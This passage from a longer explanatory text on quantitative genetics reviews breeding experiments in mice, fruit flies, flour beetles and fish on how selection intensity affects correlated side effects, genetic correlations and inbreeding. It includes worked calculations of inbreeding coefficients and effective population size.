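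Selecting on two traits at once tends to make their correlation less favorable. Bohren and colleagues credit the geneticist Lanoy Hazel with the explanation that variants good for both traits spread first and soon reach every animal. The remaining variation then comes increasingly from variants that improve one trait at the other's expense. Some experimental evidence from chickens supports this.

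### How well predictions have held up

The theory predicts that the first generation's correlated response, measured in standard deviations and divided by the selection intensity, will be the same whether the breeder selects on X and measures Y or the reverse. Experimenters can test this without knowing the genes by starting two lines from one stock, selecting each on a different trait, and checking whether the "realized" genetic correlations calculated from the two lines agree.

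Side effects sometimes rise in step with the target trait. Bohren and colleagues cite a 1953 experiment on wing and thorax length in fruit flies in which the realized correlations closely matched the correlation estimated in the original population. In chickens selected for four generations, the realized correlation between body weight and breast angle was about 0.55 in the line selected on weight and about 0.45 in the line selected on breast angle.

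The results in mice were less reassuring. Falconer's *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* treated growth on a rich diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. On each diet, Falconer selected some lines for faster growth and others for slower growth, and in every generation reared some of each line's mice on the other diet to measure the correlated response. For the first four generations, the two realized correlations were 0.67 and 0.65, so a breeder who had tested the theory up to then would have had good reason to trust it. From generation 5 to generation 13, they were 1.25 and −0.02. A fixed correlation could not account for these later results, because a true correlation can't exceed 1.

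Small experiments can also miss the prediction by chance. Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, selected floral traits upward and downward in two closely related plant species and calculated the uncertainty in the predictions. After four rounds of selection, both the direct and the correlated responses were within the prediction intervals, but the intervals were wide. In a combined analysis, the responses were smaller than predicted and differed between upward and downward selection. The largest source of uncertainty was probably *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies because only a limited number of parents breed.

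Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*) selected medaka, a small fish, for body length over six generations. They kept large, small and unselected control lines, and bred only from fish that had matured by about 75 days. Body size and maturity had a strong positive genetic correlation, so the large line should have evolved earlier maturity than the control line. Instead, it evolved later maturity, and the small line evolved earlier maturity. The small line's body size didn't change relative to the control line. Neither drift nor errors in the estimated genetic variances and covariances could explain the size of the mismatch between the predicted and observed responses.

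Le Rouzic and colleagues describe the wider experimental record as inconsistent. Theory often predicts the short-term response of a single selected trait well. Citing the geneticist Mark Gromko, they say it also predicts correlated responses at least qualitatively. In their own fish, even the qualitative predictions failed, although selection there acted on two traits at once. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad (2022), in *A method to predict the response to directional selection*, point out that prediction errors often don't average out to zero. Possible causes include selection on traits that the experimenter left out and a nonlinear relationship between genes and traits.

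Correlated responses can also turn out better than expected. Tarkington and Zufall (2024), in *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, let populations of a single-celled organism evolve for 4,000 generations at either 24°C or 37°C. Every population came to grow faster at both temperatures. When tested at 24°C, populations that had evolved at 37°C grew 191% faster than at the start, on average, compared with 187% for those that had evolved at 24°C. The experiment is a loose guide to livestock breeding because the researchers did not choose the parents and new mutations had thousands of generations to appear.

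An unreliable forecast gives some reason to go slowly. Bohren and colleagues concluded that long-term predictions would have to rely on new estimates in every generation. In the worked example, a breeder who keeps the top tenth gains 4.4 units between one estimate and the next, and a breeder who keeps the top half gains 2.0. By the time both have gained 20 units, the milder breeder has had about twice as many chances to notice an unexpected harm and change course. The extra chances help only if the breeder measures the other trait and acts on the result.

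### Genomic selection and a worsening correlation

The concern about unstable correlations has grown with *genomic selection*, in which breeders choose parents by breeding values estimated from DNA markers. In *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) simulated ten generations of it, with either 5,000 or 100,000 animals per generation. The founding parents were 13 males with either 2,500 or 50,000 females, and the effective population size was about 50. They selected only for a production trait with a heritability of 0.4, but also tracked a fitness trait with a heritability of 0.1.

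Production rose and fitness fell. The genetic correlation between them went from 0 in the first generation to −0.56 in the tenth in the smaller population, and to −0.54 in the larger one. This looks like evidence that strong selection creates its own hidden costs, but Gowane and colleagues built the decline into the simulation. They wanted to know whether a new statistical method could track a changing correlation, so they needed a correlation that changed. They calculated each animal's fitness as

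u₃ = α × (u₂ − β × u₁ × gain so far)

where u₁ is the animal's breeding value for production and u₂ is its breeding value for an unrelated trait. The constant β sets how fast the correlation changes, and α keeps the variance of fitness from growing. By changing the minus sign to a plus, they also created a second production trait, whose correlation with the first rose to +0.60 in the smaller population.

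If real correlations followed this formula, the penalty on production would grow with the gain so far, and the total harm would at first rise roughly with the square of the gain. A mild program that made half the gain of a strict one in the same time would therefore do only about a quarter of the harm. This advantage comes from the smaller gain, because the formula contains the gain and not the selection intensity. At equal gain, the two programs would have the same correlation and the same loss of fitness.

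Evidence from real animals is scarcer. Gowane and colleagues cite a 2020 study of pigs by Hidalgo and others, which found that the heritability of a growth trait halved within a few years of the start of genomic selection and that its genetic correlation with a fitness trait became 50% more negative. If nothing else changed, halving the heritability would reduce σ_AX to 71% of its former value. Each unit of growth gained would then reduce fitness by about 2.1 times (1.5/0.71) as much as before. At a given selection intensity, each generation of selection would reduce fitness about as much as before but increase growth only half as much.

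That would be a serious deterioration, but the pig study doesn't show that a milder program would have avoided it. Genomic selection allows faster gains, so the population may have reached the same point sooner than it would have under slower selection. Testing this would require a comparison population that gained the same amount under weaker selection. Gowane and colleagues also mention reports that genomic selection has accelerated harm to fitness traits in livestock, but they describe those reports as informal.

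### More change per unit of gain, or only sooner?

In the simplest genetic model, stronger selection changes the correlation only sooner. Bohren and colleagues used a standard approximation in which one generation of selection changes the frequency q of a variant by

Δq = (i × a / σ_P) × q(1 − q)

where a is the variant's effect on the target trait. If the changes are small, this is equivalent to multiplying the variant's odds, q/(1 − q), by a factor that depends on i. A breeder with twice the intensity needs about half as many generations to multiply the odds by a given amount. All the genes keep the same pace relative to one another, so both breeders pass through the same series of gene frequencies. At equal gain, they have the same covariance and have paid the same cost.

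Once selection has multiplied each variant's odds by four, the helpful variant has risen from 50% to 80% and the trade-off variant from 20% to 50%. Each has gained 30 percentage points, so their effects on the second trait cancel, and that trait is back where it started. The target trait is halfway to its maximum. From then on, the helpful variant can gain only 20 more points while the trade-off variant can gain 50, so the second trait gets worse. Gentler selection would delay this decline but not prevent it. A breeder could avoid it by stopping at the halfway point.

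Selection also changes the correlation temporarily, without much change in gene frequencies. Animals chosen as parents resemble one another in the target trait, so their offspring vary less. Itoh (1991), in *Changes in genetic correlations by index selection*, showed that selecting on one trait moves its genetic correlations toward zero. In the worked example, Itoh's method gives a correlation of −0.382 after one generation of keeping the top tenth and −0.386 after one generation of keeping the top half. Keeping the top tenth weakens the correlation slightly more, but the side effect per unit of gain stays at 0.24 under both rules. It equals the covariance of the two traits divided by the variance of the target trait, and selection shrinks both by the same factor.

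A change in the correlation can therefore be a poor guide to how the side effect has changed. Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, compared selection intensities more directly. Every generation had 48 parents, chosen from 60, 96 or 240 offspring, so 80%, 50% or 20% were selected. Each trait depended on 48 genes, and the two traits shared 12, 24 or 36 of them. Selection on one trait continued for 30 generations.

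In the version where gene effects add up, the genetic correlation stayed near its starting value when Parker kept half the offspring or more, but fell when he kept a fifth. In one case with a heritability of 0.7, it started at 0.75, was still near 0.5 after 15 generations, and dropped to almost 0.1 by generation 20. Parker's correlations were positive, but the results apply to costs as well as benefits, because a positive correlation with good health is a negative correlation with poor health.

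This comparison is between populations after the same amount of time, when the strictly selected ones had used up most of their useful variation. In one of them, the covariance had fallen from 18 to about 2 by generation 20. Selection on the target trait used up variation in the shared genes and in the target trait's other genes at the same average rate, while the second trait kept the variation in its separate genes. The correlation therefore fell even though the expected change in the second trait per unit of gain in the target trait stayed the same. Parker found that the correlated responses agreed closely with theory.

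At equal gain, strict selection can cause more drift than mild selection because it can leave fewer parents. If two breeders have the same number of candidates, drift and inbreeding build up faster for the one who keeps a tenth than for the one who keeps half. By the time their gains are equal, the variance of the chance changes in gene frequencies is about 2.3 times as large for the stricter breeder. This makes the genetic correlation less predictable, though it is as likely to improve as to get worse. If both breeders instead keep the same number of parents, as in Parker's simulations, the milder breeder accumulates 2.2 times as much variance from drift by the time the gains are equal.

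Variants with large effects are a more systematic exception, because the approximation for Δq doesn't hold for them. Suppose a rare variant adds one phenotypic standard deviation to the target trait. A carrier is 3.9 times as likely as an average animal to be in the top tenth, and 1.7 times as likely to be in the top half. One generation of strict selection, which breeds from the top tenth, therefore makes the variant 3.9 times as common. Milder selection, which breeds from the top half, needs 2.2 generations for the same overall gain and makes the variant only 3.1 times as common, or about a fifth less common than under strict selection. For a variant that adds a tenth of a standard deviation, the increases in frequency are almost identical, at 19% under strict selection and 18% under milder selection. Strict selection gets slightly more of its gain from variants with large effects. If those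 variants also do more harm for each unit of gain, as the myostatin variant in cattle might, milder selection would reduce the harm even at equal gain.

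## Experiments that varied the intensity of selection

An experimenter who varies the intensity of selection must hold constant either the number of animals tested or the number of parents. At equal gain, the two designs give opposite results for drift and inbreeding. A few research groups ran such experiments in the 1960s and 1970s with mice, fruit flies and flour beetles, which breed fast enough to make them practical.

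### Mice with one to sixteen breeding pairs

Of these experiments, the one Hanrahan, Eisen and Legates published in 1973 is the most useful for livestock breeders, because its target trait was growth. They selected mice for weight gained after weaning, in populations of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 breeding pairs. At each population size, they kept the best 25% of the mice in some lines, the best 50% in others, and all of them in unselected control lines. The experiment ran for 14 generations.

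The experimenters chose the best mice within each litter rather than the best overall. Selecting across litters tends to pick brothers and sisters from a few outstanding families, so inbreeding rises with selection intensity even if the number of parents stays the same. Selecting within litters prevents most of this. When every family contributes equally, drift is about half what it would be under random breeding, so the lines with 16 pairs (32 parents) had an intended effective population size of 62.

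The mice gained more per generation under stricter selection and tended to gain more in larger populations. The side effects on body weight at other ages and on litter size followed the same pattern. In the 16-pair lines, both traits increased. Genes for fast growth also tend to raise litter size in mice, so stricter selection brought a larger hidden benefit in litter size. In the lines with only one or two pairs, several of the side effects were negative.

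The experimenters also recorded litter weight at 12 days, the proportion of infertile matings and two indexes of reproductive performance. At a given selection intensity, traits related to reproductive fitness tended to decline most in the smallest populations (one or two pairs) and in the largest (16 pairs). They attributed the decline in the smallest populations to inbreeding depression, the loss of health or fertility that follows mating between relatives. They suggested that the decline in the largest occurred because selection had moved body weight and body fat away from the values at which mice reproduce best.

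If both explanations are right, keeping 50% instead of 25% would not have reduced the harm at equal gain. The harm in the 16-pair lines came from how far the mice had changed, so a milder line that changed as much would have suffered it too. In the smallest lines, it came from having so few parents, and the milder lines had equally few. Milder selection would also have taken longer. Based on the bell-curve intensities of 1.27 and 0.80, a line that keeps half needs about 22 generations to gain what a line that keeps a quarter gains in 14. With an effective population size of 62, the *inbreeding coefficient*, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from one ancestral copy, would be about 11% after 14 generations and 16% after 22. Over the same number of generations, keeping 50% would have reduced the harm that comes with the change in weight, but not the harm from inbreeding.

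Eisen (1975), in *Population size and selection intensity effects on long-term selection response in mice*, continued selection beyond generation 14 in lines with 4, 8 or 16 pairs. At each population size, the lines that kept 25% gained more in total than the lines that kept 50%, so the more mildly selected lines didn't catch up. Progress slowed in all the lines, and after generation 14 *realized heritability*, the gain per unit of selection applied, was clearly above zero only in the 16-pair lines. The realized genetic correlations involving litter size, litter weight and body weight also tended to decline, so early side effects again predicted later ones poorly.

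The smaller populations may have gained less in total because inbreeding stunted the mice, or because drift removed variants that selection could have used. Eisen separated the two causes by crossing the lines that kept 25% with unselected control mice. The cross removes inbreeding depression, because an offspring is unlikely to get the same harmful variant from both parents. Any remaining difference between small and large populations reflects the effect of drift. The two causes were equally important. Inbreeding had therefore reduced the gain in the target trait itself, and a breeder would notice this without measuring fertility.

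### Fruit flies selected for bristles

Frankham, Jones and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity in selection*, studied the number of bristles on one segment of a fruit fly's abdomen, a trait that is easy to count and of no commercial interest. The starting stock averaged 21.7 bristles in females and 17.7 in males. They bred populations of 10, 20 or 40 pairs and kept 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the flies they counted, alongside unselected controls. Most combinations of population size and percentage kept had two to five replicate lines, bred separately under the same rule.

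Multiplying each combination's realized heritability by the total selection applied gives its approximate gain, in bristles, after 12 generations.

| Pairs of parents | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Top 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Stricter selection usually produced more gain from the same number of parents. The exception was among lines with 20 pairs and came from one of the two replicates that kept 10%. That replicate had a realized heritability of 10.6%, compared with 16.2% in the other.

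In the lines on the table's diagonal, from top left to bottom right, the experimenters counted the same number of flies, 100 pairs per generation. Among these lines, strict selection was still ahead after 12 generations, with a gain of 6.0 bristles compared with 4.2 under the mildest of the three rules. But the mild lines responded more per unit of selection, with a realized heritability of 20% compared with 15% in the strict lines. The mild lines with 40 pairs had also overtaken the lines that kept the top 20% from only 10 pairs.

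Keeping 80% achieved very little. Frankham and colleagues expected a gain of about one bristle over the 12 generations, and the actual gain was smaller. The realized heritabilities of individual lines ranged from −3% to 46%, so chance largely hid any effect of selection. Selection this mild would probably have few side effects, but it would also give the breeder little improvement.

For 50 generations, Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) followed the lines that kept 10%, 20% or 40%. Among lines with the same number of parents, stricter selection still produced more gain, both per generation and in total. Among lines with the same number of flies counted, milder selection now produced more. But the proportion kept made only a small difference compared with the number of flies counted. After generation 16, the experimenters cut the number of parents in some sublines without changing the intensity,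 and these sublines immediately fell behind the lines they came from.

These results mostly concern the benefit of selection, but there were also signs of harm. At generations 5 and 10, the experimenters split off sublines for *relaxed selection*, a period of breeding without further selection on the target trait. In about half of the lines, bristle number fell by one or two over the next five generations. Natural selection may have pulled the trait back because the bristliest flies left fewer surviving offspring, or recombination may have broken up favorable combinations of genes that selection had assembled. Frankham and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

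In the third paper of the series, Frankham and colleagues reported more serious harm. Six lines carried recessive lethals, variants that kill any fly with two copies, and these variants also had large effects on bristle number. A breeder who looked only at bristles would have seen good progress in such a line. But six lines, spread over several population sizes and intensities, are too few to show whether milder selection would have kept the lethals out.

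### The intensity that gives the most gain

The reversal between generation 12 and generation 50 fits a theory that the geneticist Alan Robertson developed in 1960 and extended in 1970. The theory starts from the limit that Barton describes, a total gain of 2Nₑ times the first generation's. A breeder who tests T animals and keeps a proportion p has pT parents. If the effective population size is also pT, the limit is

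2pT × i × h² × σ_P

The breeder chooses p, which determines i, so the best long-run choice is the p that maximizes p × i. This product is 0.03 when the breeder keeps 1% of the population, 0.18 at 10% and 0.40 at 50%. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, so it peaks when the cut-off is in the middle. *Long-term Response*, a textbook chapter by Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch, therefore concludes that a breeder who wants the largest eventual gain should keep half the population in every generation.

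A population can take a very long time to approach its total gain. After t generations, it has made a fraction 1 − e^(−t/2Nₑ) of that gain. Suppose a breeder tests 200 animals per generation. Keeping 10% gives 20 parents, and the population makes 39% of its total gain in 20 generations. Keeping half gives 100 parents, and the population makes less than 10% of a larger total in the same time. At that point, strict selection has produced 1.8 times as much gain as mild selection, which doesn't catch up until after about 100 generations.

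In Robertson's theory, the best proportion to keep depends only on t/T, the number of generations divided by the number of animals tested. Selection should therefore be stricter in programs that are shorter or test more animals. *Population size and selection intensity effects on short-term response* (1997) tested a short program with flour beetles, using one to 16 pairs and keeping between 20% and 50% for four generations. The target was an index that combined pupal and adult weight. Keeping 20% produced the most gain and keeping 50% the least. When many beetles could be tested, selecting more strictly worked better than keeping more parents.

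In *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*, Frankham (1977) used the 50-generation fruit fly results to test the theory over a much wider range. The predicted best proportion ran from 5% to 28%. Frankham compared lines that had the same number of flies counted, at generations 12, 25, 35 and 50. The theory ranked the lines correctly in six of the seven comparisons where t/T was below about 0.18, and in none of the five where it was higher. In the later comparisons, lines that kept 40% did better than predicted and lines that kept 20% did worse.

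Chance could explain some of these failures, since replicate lines differed widely. So could genes with large effects, which selection uses up faster than the theory assumes. Frankham thought the most likely cause was that strict selection reduces the effective population size by more than the number of parents suggests. The theoretical ratio of effective to actual parents is about 0.79 when a breeder keeps 40%, 0.65 at 20% and 0.45 at 10%. Frankham acknowledged that the lines that kept 10% are a weakness in this explanation, because they should have suffered most but responded well.

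If those ratios are roughly right, the mild fruit fly lines were much less inbred than the strict lines, both after equal time and at equal gain, with the same number of flies counted. The strict lines' 10 pairs, chosen from the top 10%, count as about 9 parents, and the mild lines' 40 pairs, chosen from the top 40%, count as about 63. After 12 generations, the expected inbreeding coefficients are 50% for the strict lines and 9% for the mild lines. The mild lines would have needed about 17 generations to match the strict lines' gain of 6.0 bristles, and by then their inbreeding coefficient would have been about 13%.

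Robertson's theory identifies the proportion of a population to select for the most gain in the target trait, but it doesn't cover hidden costs. Over a long enough program, the best proportion often means fairly mild selection. In such a program, milder selection gives both more gain and less inbreeding, up to that optimum.

### Flour beetles compared at equal gain

Ruano, Orozco and López-Fanjul (1975), in *The effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egg-laying*, provide the best evidence on how much harm different selection intensities do for the same gain. They selected flour beetles for the number of eggs that virgin females laid over four days, which averaged 19 in the starting stock. In each line they scored 200 females per generation and kept the best 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% or 50%, with two replicate lines for each proportion. They chose an equal number of males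 at random, which halved the overall selection intensity compared with selecting both sexes. The number of parent pairs ranged from 10 in the strictest lines to 100 in the mildest.

Some of the chosen females died or failed to reproduce, so the beetles that became parents were less exceptional than the experimenters intended. This shortfall in selection intensity is a rough measure of reproductive fitness. The table gives the shortfall for the second half of the experiment, and gain and inbreeding after all 32 generations.

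| Females kept | Gain in eggs | Inbreeding coefficient | Shortfall in selection intensity, generations 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86 | 57% | 30% |
| 10% | 84 | 36% | 24% |
| 20% | 88 | 23% | 23% |
| 33% | 80 | 11% | 13% |
| 50% | 54 | 6% | 8% |

The first four rules ended with nearly the same gain, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The strict lines improved faster at first but then slowed sharply, and one of the two lines that kept 5% stopped improving at generation 15. By the end, keeping a third of the females had produced 93% of the gain from keeping 5%, with a fifth of the inbreeding and less than half the shortfall. These differences in inbreeding and shortfall hold both after equal time and at almost equal gain.

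Ruano and colleagues concluded that natural selection was opposing their own selection because the strictest lines had become so inbred. The results of relaxing selection gave some support to this. After seven months without selection, a line in which 20% had been kept for breeding lost 20.7 eggs and a line in which 33% had been kept lost 5.3, though the first had gained only about a tenth more under selection. The line in which half had been kept lost 3.1, which could have been chance. However, each of these results comes from a single line, and an accident destroyed all the relaxed lines from the two strictest rules, where the losses might have been largest.

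By generation 32, the strict lines had spent many generations becoming more inbred for little extra gain, and a breeder could have stopped them sooner. It is therefore fairer to strict selection to compare the lines when each had gained about 54 eggs, the final gain of the mildest lines. The inbreeding figures below assume that inbreeding rose at a steady rate. The shortfalls are averages over the first 16 generations, or over all 32 for the mildest rule. The lines gained between 51 and 66 eggs in those periods.

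| Females kept | Generations to gain 54 eggs | Estimated inbreeding coefficient | Average shortfall in selection intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 13 | 17% | 8% |
| 20% | 16 | 12% | 7% |
| 33% | 18 | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 32 | 6% | 8% |

At this gain, the measurable benefit of milder selection came from avoiding the most extreme rule. Keeping 10% instead of 5% halved the shortfall and took no longer. Milder rules hardly changed the shortfall but reduced inbreeding further, except that keeping half instead of a third did not reduce it, because the mildest lines needed almost twice as many generations. A shortfall of 6% to 8% may not be harm, since it could arise if egg counts don't exactly follow a bell curve.

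The strict lines also gained less than the breeder's equation predicted. It predicted a gain of about 5.2 eggs per generation for the lines that kept 5%, but they gained 4.1 per generation in the first half of the experiment and 1.3 in the second. The lines that kept 50% gained 1.7 per generation throughout, close to the predicted 1.9. The order in which the lines took the lead also matched Robertson's theory. Those that kept 10% led from generation 20 to 25, and those that kept 20% led after that.

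### Intensity, the number of parents and chance

After equal time, the beetle lines had less inbreeding and a smaller shortfall at each step from the strictest selection rule to the mildest. But the number of parents also rose tenfold over those steps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the harm came from selection intensity itself. The mouse experiment separated intensity from population size, and population size mattered greatly at a given intensity. A breeder could not have predicted whether a line's fertility would suffer, or explained why, from knowing only that the line had kept the top quarter.

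At equal gain, intensity is an even weaker predictor. In the beetles, it distinguished the strictest rule from the others but showed little else. In the mice, a milder rule with the same number of pairs would probably have done no better, and in the smallest populations it would have done worse. The main reason to keep a larger proportion is therefore that it keeps more parents, which a breeder can also do by testing more animals at the same intensity.

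Holding the number of parents constant doesn't fully separate intensity from inbreeding either. Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding in Populations*, followed three fruit fly lines that each had 10 pairs of parents and kept 20% for up to 28 generations. Although the selection rule never changed, effective population size was generally lowest, and inbreeding therefore fastest, while the lines were responding fastest. In some generations, only a few families supplied much of the genetic variation found five generations later. Selection within litters, as in the mouse experiment, largely avoids this problem.

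Chance limits how well any of these experiments can predict the outcome in a single population. In *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, Falconer selected several lines for weight at six weeks to see how repeatable the results were. The replicates differed significantly in every component of productivity. According to *Population structure in artificial selection studies with Drosophila melanogaster*, replicate fruit fly lines also commonly differ in how much their fitness changes under selection. Even if intensity predicts the average harm over many lines, it may be a poor guide to the harm in a breeder's only herd.

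The selected trait also matters. Egg-laying is part of reproductive fitness, so selection on it might do less harm to fertility than selection on growth, and bristle number has no obvious connection to health. Only the mice were selected for growth, as meat animals are. A stronger test would select for growth at several intensities, with the same number of parents in each line and equal contributions from every family, and would measure fertility when each line reached the same weight. Crossing each line with unselected stock, as Eisen did, would then show how much of any loss came from inbreeding and how much accompanied the increase in weight.

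## Inbreeding when few parents are chosen

Strong selection speeds up inbreeding. If a breeder tests the same number of animals but keeps a smaller proportion, there are fewer parents, and those parents are more likely to be siblings.

### The rate of inbreeding

Each parent has two copies of every gene, so N parents have 2N copies. In an ideal population, where any parental copy is equally likely to supply either of an offspring's copies, both come from the same one with probability 1/(2N). Real populations usually become inbred faster, partly because some parents leave more offspring than others. The effective population size, Nₑ, allows for this, and the rate of inbreeding per generation is

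ΔF = 1/(2Nₑ)

In each generation, the inbreeding coefficient, F, moves this fraction of the remaining distance toward 1. After t generations it is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

Suppose the breeders of the invented flocks each test 100 birds per generation, and that the effective size equals the number of parents. The strict breeder keeps ten birds, so inbreeding rises by 5% per generation. The mild breeder keeps 50, so inbreeding rises by 1%. After ten generations, F is 40% in the strict flock and 10% in the mild one. The mild flock needs 22 generations to match the strict flock's gain over those ten, and by then its F is 20%.

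The harm comes from recessive variants. Take one with frequency p. With probability F, an offspring's two copies descend from one ancestral copy, and then both are harmful with probability p. Otherwise the copies are independent, and both are harmful with probability p². The overall chance of two harmful copies is therefore

p² + F × p(1 − p)

An animal's chance of inheriting two copies of a variant with a frequency of 1% is 1 in 10,000 without inbreeding. When both flocks have made the same gain, the chance is 21 in 10,000 in the mild flock and 41 in 10,000 in the strict one.

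When a breeder keeps few males and many females, the number of males largely determines the rate of inbreeding. Half of the genes pass through each sex, and the effective population size is 4NₘN_f/(Nₘ + N_f), where Nₘ and N_f are the numbers of males and females. A scheme with 10 sires and 300 dams has an effective size of only 39. Doubling the dams to 600 hardly changes it, but doubling the sires to 20 raises it to 75.

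### Parents from the same families

Selection's tendency to pick relatives adds less inbreeding than reducing the number of parents can. Latter and Robertson (1962), in *The effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness*, bred fruit flies from ten pairs per generation. In their unselected lines, families varied in size, so the ten males were equivalent to only 4.8 and the ten females to 7.1. The formula for unequal sexes gives an effective population size of 11.5, so inbreeding rose by 4.4% per generation. They calculated that selection would increase this rate by about 20% in lines where they kept a fifth of the flies and by about 10% where they kept two-fifths.

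The rates under selection would then be 5.3% in a strict line and 4.8% in a mild one. After ten generations, F would be 42% in the strict line and 39% in the mild one. But the mild line needs between 14 and 15 generations to make the same gain, and its F would by then be about 51%. With a fixed number of parents, milder selection therefore causes slightly less inbreeding over the same time but more for the same gain. The ratios of effective to actual parents that Frankham used in 1977 imply that strict selection adds more inbreeding than this, but not enough to reverse the result at equal gain.

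The penalty also varies between generations. In the fruit fly lines that Jones followed, it was generally largest while the lines were responding fastest. This is probably because a line responds fast when its families differ greatly in their genes for the target trait, and those differences also cause more of the chosen parents to come from the best families.

*Artificial selection with differing population structures* (Rathie and Nicholas, 1980) traced this process through pedigrees. Six large lines of fruit flies were started from the same 50 families and selected for bristle number, with 20% of the flies kept in each generation. After five generations, an average of 37 families still had descendants in a line. In one line, a single family supplied 35% of all the genes by generation 17, almost twice the share of any other family in any other line. The leading contributors to five of the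 six lines were five different families. This suggests that chance had a large part in which families took over, because a family that succeeded simply by having the best genes should have done well in every line.

Selection may also make random changes in the target trait larger. In *The effect of selection intensity on genetic drift variance*, Xu analyzed an experiment on the weight of flour beetle pupae. The variance due to drift was 5.3 when 48% of the beetles became parents, 10.5 at 40% and 20.7 at 24%. Xu's theory predicted an increase, but the results matched it only qualitatively.

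### Fast and slow inbreeding

Latter and Robertson used competition to measure the harm from inbreeding. They put 25 pairs of flies from the line being tested into a bottle with 25 pairs from a standard stock that carried visible genetic markers. The flies mated and laid eggs for five days, and the experimenters then counted the offspring of each type. The ratio of the two counts, called the competitive index, reflects mating success, egg-laying and larval survival. It leaves out lifespan, because only eggs from the first day or two produced adults in time for the count.

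The original stock was a population of about 5,000 flies that had lived in the laboratory for roughly 160 generations. Its index was 3.93, meaning that it produced almost four offspring for each one from the standard stock. Latter and Robertson then mated brothers with sisters for up to ten generations.

| Generations of brother–sister mating | Inbreeding coefficient | Lines surviving | Competitive index |
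|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 3.93 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 59.4% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 7 | 78.5% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 88.6% | 42% | 0.23 |

These averages count an extinct line as zero. A single generation of brother–sister mating halved the index, and each additional 1% of inbreeding reduced it by about 2.7% of its current value. Many harmful genes acting independently, with effects that multiply, would produce this steady percentage loss. Individual lines varied widely, and one had lost only half its fitness after ten generations.

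The unselected lines with ten pairs became inbred much more slowly. Their average index was 3.50 after five generations and 3.14 after ten. Latter and Robertson continued two of the four lines, which averaged 2.34 after 15 generations and 2.39 after 25. Each 1% of inbreeding lowered the index by only about 0.7%. At generation 20, these lines had the same calculated inbreeding coefficient as the brother–sister lines at generation 4, but their index was about 2.4 instead of 0.8. Slow inbreeding still did considerable harm. Male mating success fell by about 30% in 15 generations in the two lines where the experimenters tracked it.

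Latter and Robertson could not choose between two explanations for the difference. One is *purging*. Inbreeding exposes harmful recessive variants by pairing them, and the affected flies leave fewer offspring, so the variants become rarer. Slow inbreeding in a larger population gives natural selection more time to act before a variant has spread to every fly. The other is that flies with two different versions of a gene left more offspring, which would have preserved variation and kept the flies less inbred than the calculation suggested.

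Either explanation would mean that the speed of inbreeding matters to breeders, as well as its final level. But the "slow" rate in this experiment was 4.4% per generation, close to the strict flock's 5%. If each 1% of inbreeding also lowers fitness by 0.7% in birds, the strict flock loses about 25% of its fitness after ten generations and the mild flock about 7%. At equal gain, the losses are 25% and 13%. The mild flock might lose even less because its inbreeding increases by only 1% per generation, but Latter and Robertson did not test a rate that slow.

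Pérez-Pereira, Pouso and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term exhaustion of the inbreeding load in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied slower inbreeding over a much longer time. They used two large fruit fly populations, with effective sizes of about 1,400 and 1,000, and smaller lines bred from each, with effective sizes of about 50. They measured the remaining hidden harm by comparing the number of pupae from brother-sister matings with the number from unrelated pairs. At the start, an inbreeding coefficient of 25% would have reduced the number of pupae in the larger population by an estimated 39%. After 234 generations, the estimated reduction was about 4%, which was not clearly different from zero. The smaller lines also ended with almost no hidden harm.

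Drift alone would have removed the harmful variants far more slowly and with a much larger loss of fitness. Purging had therefore worked, though imperfectly, even at an effective size of 50. At the last count, the smaller lines from the two populations produced 17% and 9% fewer pupae than the large populations they came from. Some harmful variants had probably spread to every fly in a line, so comparing inbred with unrelated matings within that line could no longer detect them.

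Purging is also slow. The smaller lines took between a few dozen and more than a hundred generations to lose their hidden harm, and they came from populations that had already been purging for more than 80 generations. In cattle, a few dozen generations would take about a century. Pérez-Pereira and colleagues also cite a fruit fly experiment with an effective size of 32 that found no sign of purging after 19 generations, perhaps because it was too short. A variant that is harmless in a comfortable laboratory isn't purged there, but it may be harmful in a tougher environment. Gradual change therefore reduces the damage from inbreeding but can't be relied on to prevent it over the length of an ordinary breeding program.

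### Strict selection without much harm

Weber (1996), in *Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations of Drosophila*, found that fruit flies bred only from the top few percent for a hundred generations were not in very poor condition, which suggests that strict selection is not harmful in itself. Weber selected two populations for performance in a wind tunnel and kept the fastest 4.5% on average, a selection intensity of about 2.1. The estimated effective population sizes were between 500 and 1,000.

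Such large numbers were practical because the flies sort themselves. *Multifaceted, Cross-Generational Costs of Hybridization in Sibling Drosophila species* describes a later tunnel, modeled on Weber's, with 15 connected chambers and a headwind that increases by 2 cm per second from one chamber to the next. The flies move upwind until they can go no farther, and the wind then blows them into the nearest chamber. Selecting even 500 parents from the top 4.5% requires testing about 11,000 flies per generation, too many to measure by hand.

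The average apparent flying speed rose from about 2 to 170 cm per second in 100 generations, and progress slowed but never stopped. Weber tested the flies' competitive fitness in generations 50 and 85, and the selected lines had lost little or none compared with the controls. Weber also relaxed selection in some sublines in generations 65 and 85. Their apparent speed fell very little or not at all, which suggests that natural selection was not working against the higher speed.

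The inbreeding formula partly explains this result. With an effective size of 500 to 1,000, the inbreeding coefficient reaches only 5% to 10% after 100 generations, whereas Latter and Robertson's unselected flies passed 10% in their third generation.

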